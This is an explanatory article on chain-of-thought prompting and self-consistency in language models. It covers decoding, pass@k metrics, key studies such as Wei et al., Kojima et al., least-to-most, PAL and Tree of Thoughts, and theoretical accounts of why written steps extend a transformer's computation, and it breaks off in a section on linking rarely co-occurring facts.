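# Step-by-step prompting and self-consistency in language models: how they work and what they do to capability

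## What is a chain of thought, and what had been tried before it?

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before its final answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the name in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They preferred it to "explanation" because explanations usually come after the answer. The order matters because a model produces text from left to right, so only what comes before the answer can affect it. Writing out the steps often makes a model's answers more accurate. Self-consistency, which samples several chains of thought for one question and returns the most frequent final answer, often improves accuracy further. Neither method changes the model, though developers have since trained models to write such steps unprompted.

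### How a model produces text

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of one. In an illustration from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If it picks "all", the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77. This repeats until the output is complete, so at every step after the first, the model's input includes its own earlier output.

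The program's method for picking a token is chosen separately from the model. *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) describes greedy decoding as the simplest strategy. It always takes the most likely next token, so the same prompt should always yield the same text. Sampling draws the token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how varied the draws are. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, then rescales them to sum to one. At T = 1, the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to about 0.58, while that of "that" falls from 0.08 to about 0.02. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one, which is why researchers write greedy decoding as temperature 0.

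A prompt is the text a user gives a model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, described ways to specify a task in a prompt. A few-shot prompt contains several worked examples (typically 10 to 100 in the paper) followed by a new case for the model to complete. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction. The paper contrasted both with fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples of the task, typically thousands of them. Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

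Jurafsky and Martin think that the examples in a prompt mainly show the model what the task is and what form the output should take, rather than teach it how to do the task. They point out that even examples with wrong answers can improve results. A base model, which has learned only to predict text, depends heavily on such cues. Developers usually train it further on instructions paired with suitable responses, and a plain request is then often enough.

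### One problem, answered twice

Wei and colleagues illustrate their method with a problem about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 to make lunch and bought 6 more. The question is how many apples it has now. Before this question, the prompt gives a solved example in which Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. In the ordinary version of the prompt, the example states only that the answer is 11. The model also gives a direct answer, meaning a final answer with no written reasoning before it, and incorrectly answers 27.

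In the other version, the solved example includes its working: Roger started with 5 balls, 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The model now writes that the cafeteria had 23 apples and used 20, leaving 23 − 20 = 3, and that with 6 more it has 3 + 6 = 9, which is the right answer. The two prompts differ only in the working shown for the tennis balls. Writing out the steps lets the model do one small operation at a time on numbers already in the text, instead of having to produce the right number straight from the question.

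One problem proves little, so the gain from a chain of thought has to be measured over a whole set of problems. The gain is accuracy with a chain of thought minus accuracy with a direct answer, in percentage points.

### Counting correct answers

Accuracy is a simple matter when a model answers each question once. When it answers many times there are several things to count. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled solution is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k is correct. The usual way of estimating them comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, who were testing Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote short programs. For each problem they drew n samples, at least as many as k, and counted the number c that passed the problem's tests. Then

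pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible k-sized draws that contain no correct sample.

Suppose 2 of 10 samples are correct and k is 5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to draw five samples, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them contain only wrong ones, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. Chen and colleagues warn against treating the observed rate of 0.2 as the true one and computing 1 − 0.8⁵, which gives about 0.67. That estimate is biased downward because chance errors in the observed rate do not cancel after the fifth power is taken. The score for a benchmark is the mean of the per-problem figures.

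Pass@k can be far higher than pass@1. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample each, and 70.2% with 100 samples each. But the larger figure assumes that somebody can recognise the correct sample, which Chen and colleagues compare to having an oracle that knows the tests in advance. In their tests, a further-trained version of Codex produced at least one correct program in 100 samples for 77.5% of the problems, but choosing the sample with the highest average token probability solved only 44.5%.

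Majority-vote accuracy is the share of problems on which the most frequent final answer among the samples is correct. The vote requires no oracle, and its result can differ from pass@k. In the example above, 2 of the 10 samples are correct, so pass@10 is 1. The correct answer wins the vote if the eight wrong samples all give different answers, but loses if three of them give the same wrong answer.

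The best temperature differs between these measures. For one small Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a higher temperature produces more varied samples, which makes it more likely that at least one of many is right. A comparison that uses a single temperature for every k will therefore favor the model at some values of k and understate its performance at others.

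### The recurring benchmarks

Most of the evidence on chains of thought comes from a few benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers.

- GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems in words, each taking between 2 and 8 steps, of which about 1,000 are for testing.
- MATH-500 consists of 500 competition problems that Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, picked at random from the test portion of a larger set called MATH.
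- MMLU, from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level.
- GPQA Diamond has 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists can answer and most skilled outsiders cannot, even with a web search.
- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a yearly contest of 15 problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing is close to useless.
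- BIG-Bench Hard has 6,511 questions in 23 varied tasks, chosen, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), because no language model then outperformed the average human rater on them.

Such test sets become less useful as models improve. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) reported in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* that leading models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard by early 2025. They also found flaws that had been there from the start. Eight of the 23 tasks offer only two possible answers, so guessing scores well, and some questions have shortcuts. For example, in a task on recognising shapes from drawing commands, three line commands always meant a triangle. They replaced every task with a harder one. On the new set, the best general-purpose model averaged 9.8% and the best reasoning model 44.8%. These averages are harmonic means, which a few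 very low scores pull down sharply.

### Written steps before prompting

The idea that a model should show its working is older than chain-of-thought prompting. Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017), in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, collected about 100,000 algebra problems, each with five answer options and a rationale, which is a solution written in words and formulas. They took some problems from sources of practice questions for graduate admission tests and paid online workers to write the rest. Their model generated a sequence of instructions, drawn from 22 operations such as adding, taking a logarithm or copying a word. Running these instructions produced the text of the rationale and then the answer.

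The model chose the correct option 36.4% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, and mostly succeeded on problems that take one or two operations. Standard neural networks of the time stayed at about 20%, even though they were trained on the same rationales. The approach needed the 100,000 rationales, an architecture built for arithmetic, and a search procedure to find instructions that could have produced each rationale, none of which prompting later required.

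By 2021 large pretrained models had made the special architecture unnecessary. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) created GSM8K, a set of math word problems with solutions written out by people, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on about 7,500 of them. A model with 6 billion parameters (weights) solved 20.6% of the test problems when trained to write the full solution before the answer, and 5.2% when trained to give only the answer.

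Even so, one early mistake could ruin a solution, because the model could not go back and correct it. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning alone would need a model with 10¹⁶ parameters, over 50,000 times the size of the largest GPT-3, to solve 80% of the test problems. They therefore trained a second model, called a verifier, to score candidate solutions. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one correct or incorrect by its final answer alone, and trained the verifier to predict the label. For each test problem, they sampled 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest score.

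With a verifier, the 6-billion-parameter model did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. But accuracy began to fall when the verifier had more than about 400 candidate solutions to choose from. Cobbe and colleagues put this down to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, which a larger search is more likely to turn up. This weakness recurs wherever one model grades another. They also got better results by taking a vote among a few of the top-scoring solutions. Self-consistency later used voting without a verifier, so it needed neither the labelled solutions nor the second round of training.

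At about the same time, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before answering. To add 29 and 57, the model writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and then answers 86. The training examples involved adding numbers of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad learned the task and generalized to some extent to nine and ten digits. Models that answered directly failed even at the largest size tested, one billion parameters.

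Nye and colleagues tested whether scratchpad models did better only because their training examples contained every step, which gave them more to learn from. They took a model trained with the scratchpad and trained it further to answer directly. It did no better than a model that had never seen the steps, so the benefit seems to come from writing the steps while answering.

The scratchpad needed a lot of data. When models were trained on 374 programming problems to predict the output of real Python programs, the scratchpad model scored 5.1% and the model that predicted the output directly scored 10.3%. Adding about 17,000 model-written programs to the training data raised the scratchpad model to 17.3%, while the direct model scored 5.1%. For arithmetic, somebody also had to design the layout of the steps. With both a scratchpad and a chain of thought, the model reads back tokens it has already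 written. The formats differ, and *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, fairly describes the scratchpad as a managed workspace and the chain of thought as a looser sequence.

One experiment by Nye and colleagues came very close to chain-of-thought prompting. With four worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, a model of 137 billion parameters evaluated 20.1% of polynomials correctly with a scratchpad and 8.8% without. Wei and colleagues went further by writing the examples in ordinary language and applying the method to many kinds of question. For most of their arithmetic tests, they used the same eight hand-written examples, whereas earlier methods had used thousands of solutions. However, their method needed a very large model.

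Nye and colleagues had also proposed replacing the examples with a reward for correct answers, so that the model would learn how to use the scratchpad by itself. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained, usually by this general kind of reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. It does so without worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step.

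## How do prompts make a model reason step by step?

A language model continues the text in its prompt, so a prompt can produce a chain of thought by making written reasoning steps the likely continuation. Wei and colleagues did this by putting worked examples in the prompt. Other researchers soon replaced the examples with a single sentence, or wrote prompts that also control how a model divides up a problem, does its arithmetic or abandons a bad start. These experiments used models from 2022 and 2023, which later models have overtaken.

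### Eight worked examples

Wei and colleagues did not tune the wording of their eight hand-written examples. They used the same eight for every arithmetic benchmark except AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems that Ling and colleagues collected. For AQuA, they took four examples from its training data.

"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" compared prompts with and without worked reasoning steps, using greedy decoding, on five families of models: GPT-3 and Codex from OpenAI, and LaMDA, PaLM and UL2 from Google. These are some of the results on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

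| Model | Parameters (billions) | Direct answer (%) | Chain of thought (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |
| LaMDA | 8 | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 | 5.7 | 8.2 | +2.5 |
| LaMDA | 137 | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |
| UL2 | 20 | 4.1 | 4.4 | +0.3 |
| PaLM | 8 | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| PaLM | 62 | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540 | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |
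| Codex | not given | 19.7 | 63.1 | +43.4 |

With step-by-step prompting, the largest PaLM model slightly beat the previous best result of 55%. Cobbe and colleagues had reached that result by fine-tuning GPT-3 on thousands of solutions and adding a verifier.

The gain was larger on problems that take more steps. On word problems with a single operation, the largest PaLM scored 94.1% with or without a chain of thought. On MultiArith, whose problems take several operations, a chain of thought raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%.

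Wei and colleagues also tested chain-of-thought prompting outside arithmetic. On StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several facts (would a pear sink in water?), it raised the largest PaLM's accuracy from 68.6% to 77.8%. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the largest PaLM gained less than two points and the largest GPT-3 lost six. The models also had to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". The examples in the prompt contained only two-word names, but with a chain of thought the largest PaLM still solved 63% of four-word names, where direct answers failed.

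### How large does the model have to be?

Wei and colleagues concluded that the method helps only models of about 100 billion parameters. Smaller models, they found, wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. But their results suggest that the threshold is lower and varies between models. The method tripled PaLM's GSM8K score at 62 billion parameters but raised LaMDA's only a little at 68 billion. The evidence better supports their narrower statement, in an appendix, that a chain of thought hurts most models below 10 billion parameters.

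Researchers examined 45 wrong solutions from the 62-billion-parameter PaLM to see what a larger model would fix. In 20 the model misunderstood the problem, in 18 it left out one step, and 7 had other faults. The largest PaLM corrected a substantial share of each kind. One problem was to find how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from 4 feet of wire. The smaller model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the larger one converted 4 feet to 48 inches, divided by 6 and answered 8.

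### What do the steps contribute?

Compared with an ordinary prompt, one with worked examples leads the model to write down an equation, makes its output longer, and may help it use relevant knowledge. Wei and colleagues tested each of these differences separately using ablations, experiments that remove part of a method to see whether the effect remains. On GSM8K, the largest LaMDA model scored 6.5% with direct answers and 14.3% with full chains of thought.

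When the examples showed only an equation before the answer, the model scored 5.4%, so writing out the equation does not alone explain the gain on these problems. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first half of a ping-pong session and 25% more in the second half. When prompted for only an equation, the model confused the session's minutes with the points and answered 6. With a chain of thought, it worked out that he scored 5 points in the second half and correctly answered 9 in total. Equations helped on easier problems, where the wording translates almost directly into an equation.

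In the next test, the model wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, one for each character in the equation, and scored 6.4%. This rules out the idea that a few more tokens of computation are enough, whatever the tokens are. Longer output could still have an effect, because the row of dots was only as long as the equation, which was shorter than a full chain of thought.

In the final ablation, the reasoning came after the answer, and the model scored 6.1%. If the worked examples helped only by activating knowledge from training, they should have helped here too. The gap was larger on the last-letter task, where the model scored 77.5% with the reasoning first and 0% with the answer first. Together the ablations suggest that the content of the steps matters and that the steps have to come before the answer, but they don't show how the steps help.

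The exact wording mattered less for arithmetic. Two co-authors wrote their own chains of thought for the same eight questions, and the model scored 15.5% and 17.6%. With a deliberately terse version it scored 11.1%, well above its score for direct answers. Other tasks were more sensitive to the wording. In one, the model has to track whether a coin is still heads up after several people flip it or leave it alone. Its accuracy ranged from 71.4% to 99.6% depending on who had written the examples. For reversing a list of five items, two co-authors could not write a prompt that worked, and a third wrote one that worked perfectly.

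### Were the written steps correct?

A right answer can follow from bad reasoning, so Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's chains of thought that ended in the correct answer to a GSM8K problem. Nearly all were sound. They report two that were right by luck in the main text, but one in the appendix. In the appendix's example, a third of 36 penguins go swimming and another third go inside. The model calculated that each group has 12 penguins and answered 12, without subtracting to find how many were left. Such luck is rare when the answer can be any number, but Wei and colleagues warn that it is much more common with yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

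They also read 50 chains of thought with wrong answers:

- 8% were correct except for a slip in calculation, such as 3 × 25 × 8 = 300.
- 16% used a wrong number in an otherwise sound argument, for example multiplying 15 hours a week by a wage of 30 instead of by 50 weeks.
- 22% lacked one step. In one of these, the model worked out that two recipes have 20 and 40 instructions but never added them.
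- 54% had larger faults, nearly always including a misunderstanding of the question.

So almost half of the failures were close to a correct solution. But the model was weak, solving only one problem in seven, and a stronger one could make a quite different mix of errors.

### "Let's think step by step"

Someone has to write worked examples, and they suit some questions better than others. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) used a prompt without any. After the question, they started the model's answer with "Let's think step by step," and the model continued by writing out steps.

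A single opening sentence, unlike worked examples, does not show a model how to end its answer, so Kojima and colleagues ran the model a second time to get a final answer. The second prompt contained the question, the opening sentence and the model's reasoning, followed by "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". A program then took the first number in the reply, so "probably 375 and 376" counted as 375.

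With this one sentence added to the prompt, the largest GPT-3 solved 78.7% of the MultiArith problems, compared with 17.7% when it answered directly. On GSM8K, its accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7%, and the largest PaLM's rose from 12.5% to 43.0%. Eight worked examples were better still, giving GPT-3 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K. Eight examples that showed only the answers gave 33.8% and 15.6%, well below the results with the single sentence.

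Kojima and colleagues compared 16 opening phrases on MultiArith. "Let's think step by step" did best, and "First," came close at 77.3%. "Let's think" reached only 57.5%. Phrases unrelated to reasoning did not help. "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%, slightly below direct answers. "Don't think. Just feel.", which discourages reasoning, scored 18.8%, about the same as direct answers. The phrase therefore has to encourage reasoning, but the differences among phrases that do are hard to predict.

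Some of the reported gains depend on how the experimenters extracted the direct answers. On StrategyQA, GPT-3's accuracy appeared to rise from 12.7% to 54.8% with a chain of thought. When the prompt used the plainer ending "The answer is", direct answers scored 54.3% and the chain of thought 52.3%, so the gain disappeared. On MultiArith, the chain of thought still raised accuracy from 22.7% to 79.3% with the same ending.

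On CommonsenseQA, the sentence lowered accuracy. When asked where a well-used toy car is likely to be, the model reasoned that the car would be in a child's room and that a child's room is in a house, then chose "house" over the expected "child's room". On arithmetic, it sometimes reached the right answer, kept reasoning and changed it to a wrong one.

Small models gained nothing from the sentence either. But Kojima and colleagues note that the largest GPT-3 was fine-tuned on different data from the smaller versions. Wei and colleagues used the same models, so the difference in data, as well as size, could explain the jump within the GPT-3 family in both studies.

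Worked examples help most when they come from the same kind of problem as the test. When Kojima and colleagues gave GPT-3 worked examples from CommonsenseQA and tested it on MultiArith, it scored 27.0%, compared with 78.7% when they gave it no examples and only added the sentence "Let's think step by step."

### Solving subproblems in order

Worked examples also lose much of their effect when the new problem is longer than any of them. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) addressed this with two kinds of prompt in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The first kind asks the model to break the problem into easier ones. The second kind asks it to solve one of these, and the model gets one such prompt for each easier problem, in order, with the earlier answers included.

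Suppose the task is to join the last letters of "think, machine, learning". The model first breaks this into progressively longer lists, starting with "think", then "think, machine", then all three words. It works out that "think, machine" gives "ke". The next prompt contains that result, so the model only has to add the "g" of "learning" to get "keg". In an ordinary chain of thought, it would gather all the letters from the beginning.

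With least-to-most prompting and two solved lists as examples, Codex got 74.0% of 12-word lists right, compared with 31.8% for chain-of-thought prompting. Using eight examples raised the chain-of-thought score only to 38.4%. The improvement was even larger on SCAN, a test of turning commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions. When the test sequences were longer than those in the training data, accuracy was 99.7% with least-to-most prompting and 16.2% with chain-of-thought prompting.

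The model has to run once to divide the problem and once more for each subproblem, so a 12-word list takes about a dozen runs. Someone also has to write new examples of how to divide problems for each kind of task.

On GSM8K, Zhou and colleagues put both stages into one prompt. This scored 62.4%, only slightly more than the 60.9% for chain-of-thought prompting, though the difference was six points on problems of five or more steps. They found that the model could solve almost all of the remaining problems if a person divided them up. Finding the subproblems is often the hard part of a word problem, and this method still relies on the same model to do it.

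### Writing a program and running it

A chain of thought can set out a problem correctly and still get the arithmetic wrong. In the sample that Wei and colleagues read, 42% of the wrong solutions contained a calculation error, usually along with other mistakes. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had the model write its steps as a Python program, then ran the program to get the answer.

In one example, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The program stores 23, 5 and 3 under names such as "bagel_cost", multiplies the number of bagels by the price, and subtracts the result from her money. Python runs the program and returns 8, so the model has to choose the operations but doesn't have to do the arithmetic itself.

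Codex scored 72.0% on GSM8K when it wrote programs and 65.6% with an ordinary chain of thought. When Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each problem with a random number of up to seven digits, accuracy fell to 61.2% with programs and 23.1% with a chain of thought. They compared 25 chains of thought for the original problems with those for the large-number versions, and in 16 cases the wording was almost identical. This means the large numbers mostly caused errors in the calculation rather than in the plan.

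Accuracy on GSM8K fell to 23.2% when the model had to work out the result of its own program instead of having Python run it. When Python ran the program but the variables had meaningless names and there were no comments, accuracy fell to 59.0%, below that of an ordinary chain of thought. Variable names don't affect how Python runs a program, but they seem to help the model keep track of what each number stands for.

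Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) independently developed nearly the same method in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. They point out that if a model gets each addition right 90% of the time, it has less than a 1% chance of getting 50 in a row right, whereas a program can do all 50 in a short loop. With GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, programs raised accuracy on GSM8K from 92.0% to 97.2%. Some problems still needed reasoning in words after the program ran. For example, if a program finds that two trains meet 2.05 hours after 11 a.m., the model has to convert that into a time of day.

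This method needs only one run of the model per problem, so the main extra requirement is software to run the code. The 2025 survey *Advancing Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes this dependence on outside tools as the method's main limitation. The method also needs a model that writes code well. Gao and colleagues got better results from a chain of thought when they used an early version of GPT-3 that wrote code poorly.

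### Searching a tree of possible steps

In all of these methods, the model commits to each step as it writes it. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) instead compares several possible next steps and drops the poor ones. A separate program manages the search by prompting the model to propose steps, prompting it again to score the results, and choosing which partial solutions to continue.

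"Tree of Thoughts" tests its method on the Game of 24, in which the player makes 24 from four numbers, using each once. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model might propose several first steps, including 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. It then rates each position "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", according to how likely the remaining numbers are to make 24. The program keeps the five best positions and asks the model for the next step from each. From 4, 4 and 10, one next step is 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6, and the last step is 4 × 6 = 24.

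On 100 fairly hard games, GPT-4 succeeded 74% of the time with this search and 4.0% with a single chain of thought. In about 60% of all chains, the first step had already made 24 impossible, and the model could not go back and change it. Majority voting over 100 chains of thought reached only 9.0%. At least one of the 100 chains was correct in 49% of games, which is the fairer figure to compare with 74% because a simple program can check whether an equation makes 24.

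For small crosswords, the program tried one sequence of answers at a time and backtracked whenever the model rated a remaining clue as no longer solvable. GPT-4 got 60% of the words right with backtracking and 20% without it.

Searching for a solution to one Game of 24 took about 5,500 tokens of output, roughly 80 times as many as a single chain of thought. It cost $0.74, compared with $0.47 for 100 chains of thought. Yao and colleagues had also chosen tasks that call for search. On 100 GSM8K problems, a simpler version of their method scored 90%, compared with 86% for a chain of thought. They recommend their method only for tasks on which a chain of thought does poorly.

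The method also depends on the model having good steps to choose from. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, won 19% of the games. When GPT-4 proposed the steps and GPT-3.5 scored them, the pair won 64%, but they won only 31% when GPT-3.5 proposed and GPT-4 scored.

### Which of these prompts remain in use?

Reasoning models, which write a chain of thought unprompted, have made the original prompts less useful. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI advised users of its o-series reasoning models to avoid the phrase "think step by step". In its guide to GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, OpenAI recommends describing the desired outcome and leaving out step-by-step instructions unless the exact steps matter.

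Hand-written examples of reasoning have become less useful even in models without such training. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that they were largely ineffective for the open models of its time and that an instruction alone could work better. Traditional chain-of-thought prompting is still useful when a model's built-in reasoning is switched off. Anthropic recommends it for that case in its guide to extended thinking, with tags to mark off the reasoning.

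The ideas behind least-to-most and program-aided prompting survive in more general forms. Anthropic's *Prompt engineering overview* still lists prompt chaining, in which the output of one prompt feeds into the next. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, written for models up to Claude Fable 5.2, covers tool use, which lets a model hand work to other software much as Gao and colleagues handed arithmetic to Python. There is less evidence that tree of thoughts is still in use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) teaches it, but textbooks sometimes include methods that people no longer use.

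## Why does writing out steps change the answer?

The ablations by Wei and colleagues did not settle how a chain of thought helps, and researchers have since developed several explanations. Writing out steps may let a model carry out a longer sequence of calculations than it can complete before producing a single token. It may also let the model connect facts that seldom appear together in the training text. Worked examples may teach little reasoning and mainly show what form the output should take. These explanations are compatible, and each fits some tasks better than others.

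### A fixed number of layers for each token

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. At each token, a layer combines information from that token and the earlier ones, then passes the result to the next layer. A model with 64 layers therefore has 64 rounds of computation to turn a question into the first token of its answer. A longer question adds tokens for each layer to process in parallel, but it doesn't add rounds.

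Writing a token gets around this limit. The top layer's output determines the token, which enters the bottom layer on the next run, so a result that took 64 rounds to reach becomes the starting point for another 64. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as an increase in the model's "effective depth", which grows with the number of tokens it writes.

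In the coin-flip task, for example, a coin might start heads up, then Ann flips it, Bob leaves it alone and Cara flips it. A model that writes "tails, tails, heads" needs only the last word and the next person's action at each step, however many people there are, while a model that answers directly has to account for everyone's actions at once.

The coin does have a shortcut, because all that matters is whether the number of flips is odd or even. A transformer can count the flips in parallel if it stores numbers precisely enough. Tracking five cups through a shuffle is harder, because counting the swaps of each kind does not determine where the cups end up. Swapping the first two cups and then the second and third gives a different arrangement from making the same swaps in the opposite order.

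### What the theorems prove

To find the limits of direct answers, theorists compare a transformer to a circuit of simple logic gates. If the number of layers is fixed, so is the depth of the circuit, meaning the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what such a model can do as questions get longer, depending on how many steps it writes:

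- With no steps, it cannot track five cups through arbitrarily many swaps.
- If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the question's length (about ten for a thousand tokens), it gains little at most. Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem that such a short chain would help to solve.
- If the number of steps grows in proportion to the question's length, it can imitate any procedure that reads tokens one by one and keeps track of which of a fixed set of states it is in. Both the coin and the cups are of this kind.
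- If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the length, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Running a large model that many times would probably be impractical.

Merrill and Sabharwal let the precision of the model's numbers increase slowly with the length of the text. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) keeps it constant, which is closer to real hardware. Under that assumption, a transformer that answers directly cannot tell whether the number of heads in a long enough series of coin flips is odd or even. If it writes steps, it can simulate any circuit by writing the value of one gate at a time.

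Feng and colleagues proved similar results for arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations. To answer these directly, a transformer with a fixed number of layers would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem. A transformer that writes out its working, performing one operation per line and copying the rest, needs only five layers of constant width for arithmetic expressions of any length. Answering directly is hard because so many operations depend on the results of earlier ones, rather than because of the total amount of calculation.

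Most of the impossibility results depend on the widely believed but unproved conjecture that circuits of fixed depth are weaker than circuits whose depth grows slowly with the input. The positive results show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them, and Merrill and Sabharwal also use an idealised transformer. Above all, the theorems concern questions that keep getting longer while the model stays the same, so they do not settle whether a model with dozens of layers needs written steps for a school problem with eight operations.

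### Do models run out of layers?

Li and colleagues trained small transformers to track five objects through a series of rearrangements. Some models learned to answer directly, and others to write the arrangement after each move. A control group received the intermediate arrangements as extra training targets but could not write them down and read them back. The researchers used this group to test whether steps help only by giving a model more to learn from, as Nye and colleagues had done for the scratchpad. Only the models that wrote their steps solved the task well. The others mostly stayed near 20%, the rate for guessing one position out of five. On addition modulo 7, which a transformer can do in parallel, even shallow models in the control group did well on sequences of moderate length.

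He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured how many moves a model can track without writing out steps. Each move was one of 60 rearrangements of five objects, out of 120 possible, and they trained small models to give the combined result after each move. Two-layer models could track about 8 moves, four-layer models about 30, and eight-layer models about 110. When four-layer models wrote out the steps, they solved every length tested, up to 128 moves.

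In one of their results, models that recorded the arrangement only after every few moves did no better than chance, even though four layers can handle about 30 moves at once. The models had enough layers, so the obstacle seems to be what they managed to learn.

The same account explains why a row of dots did not help in the ablation by Wei and colleagues. As Li and colleagues point out, a written token helps by carrying an intermediate result back to the bottom of the network, and a dot carries none. Filler tokens do give a model more positions at which to work in parallel, which could be enough for some tasks. They reproduced some of the gain in 2024 experiments by Jacob Pfau and others, but He and colleagues, who cite these experiments, argue that this can happen only on tasks that a model can do in parallel.

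Ordinary benchmarks are messier than shuffled-object tasks. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) tested three open models without built-in reasoning: Qwen-2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. Direct answers were limited to 32 or 64 tokens on most benchmarks, which left no room for working, while chain-of-thought answers could use up to 2,048. Kurtulush also sorted the problems by number of steps, counting calculations for GSM8K and using the number of equations as a rough guide for MATH. These are the results for the largest model.

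| Steps in the problem | GSM8K, direct answer (%) | GSM8K, chain of thought (%) | MATH, direct answer (%) | MATH, chain of thought (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2 | 97.9 | 45.5 | 88.3 |
| 2–3 | 53.8 | 94.8 | 31.0 | 88.4 |
| 4–6 | 18.0 | 91.5 | 21.7 | 85.1 |
| 7 or more | 7.1 | 92.9 | 15.4 | 82.7 |

As problems took more steps, accuracy with a chain of thought fell by only about five points, while the accuracy of direct answers fell by 30 points on MATH and 47 on GSM8K. (Only 14 of the GSM8K problems took seven or more steps, so the last row is less certain for that benchmark.) If problems with more steps were simply harder in every way, accuracy with a chain of thought should also have fallen sharply. The three models still gained 60 to 65 points when Kurtulush used versions of the GSM8K problems with new names and numbers, so memorised answers do not explain the gain either.

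The other benchmarks are a weaker test. Kurtulush had predicted that a chain of thought would not help, and might hurt, on MMLU and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, because most of their questions need little step-by-step calculation. The gains were between 0 and 4.6 points. But direct answers already scored 82% to 95% on ARC-Challenge, leaving little room for improvement, and Kurtulush warns that the models may have seen the questions during training. The gains may therefore be small because of contamination, not because the questions need few steps.

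On HumanEval, the 164 programming problems that Chen and colleagues used to test Codex, the effect ranged from a loss of 28.7 points for the smallest model to a gain of 23.2 for the largest. Kurtulush has no explanation for the loss. The direct condition allowed up to 256 tokens for the program, so the model could still build up a solution as it wrote.

Throughout the experiment, a longer chain meant more computation as well as more written results, and Kurtulush did not separate the two. The theorem that inspired the study applies only to prompts far longer than anyone could write, so it motivated the predictions but did not strictly imply them. Still, direct accuracy fell, as one would expect if the number of layers were the limiting factor.

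### Linking facts that seldom appear together

Writing out the first step can help even when a question needs only two. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) gives the example "What is the climate of France's capital?" A Wikipedia page about a country names its capital, and a page about a city describes its climate, but the country's page seldom describes the capital's climate. A model trained on such pages has little direct evidence linking France to an oceanic climate. If it first writes that the capital is Paris, it can use two links it has seen often.

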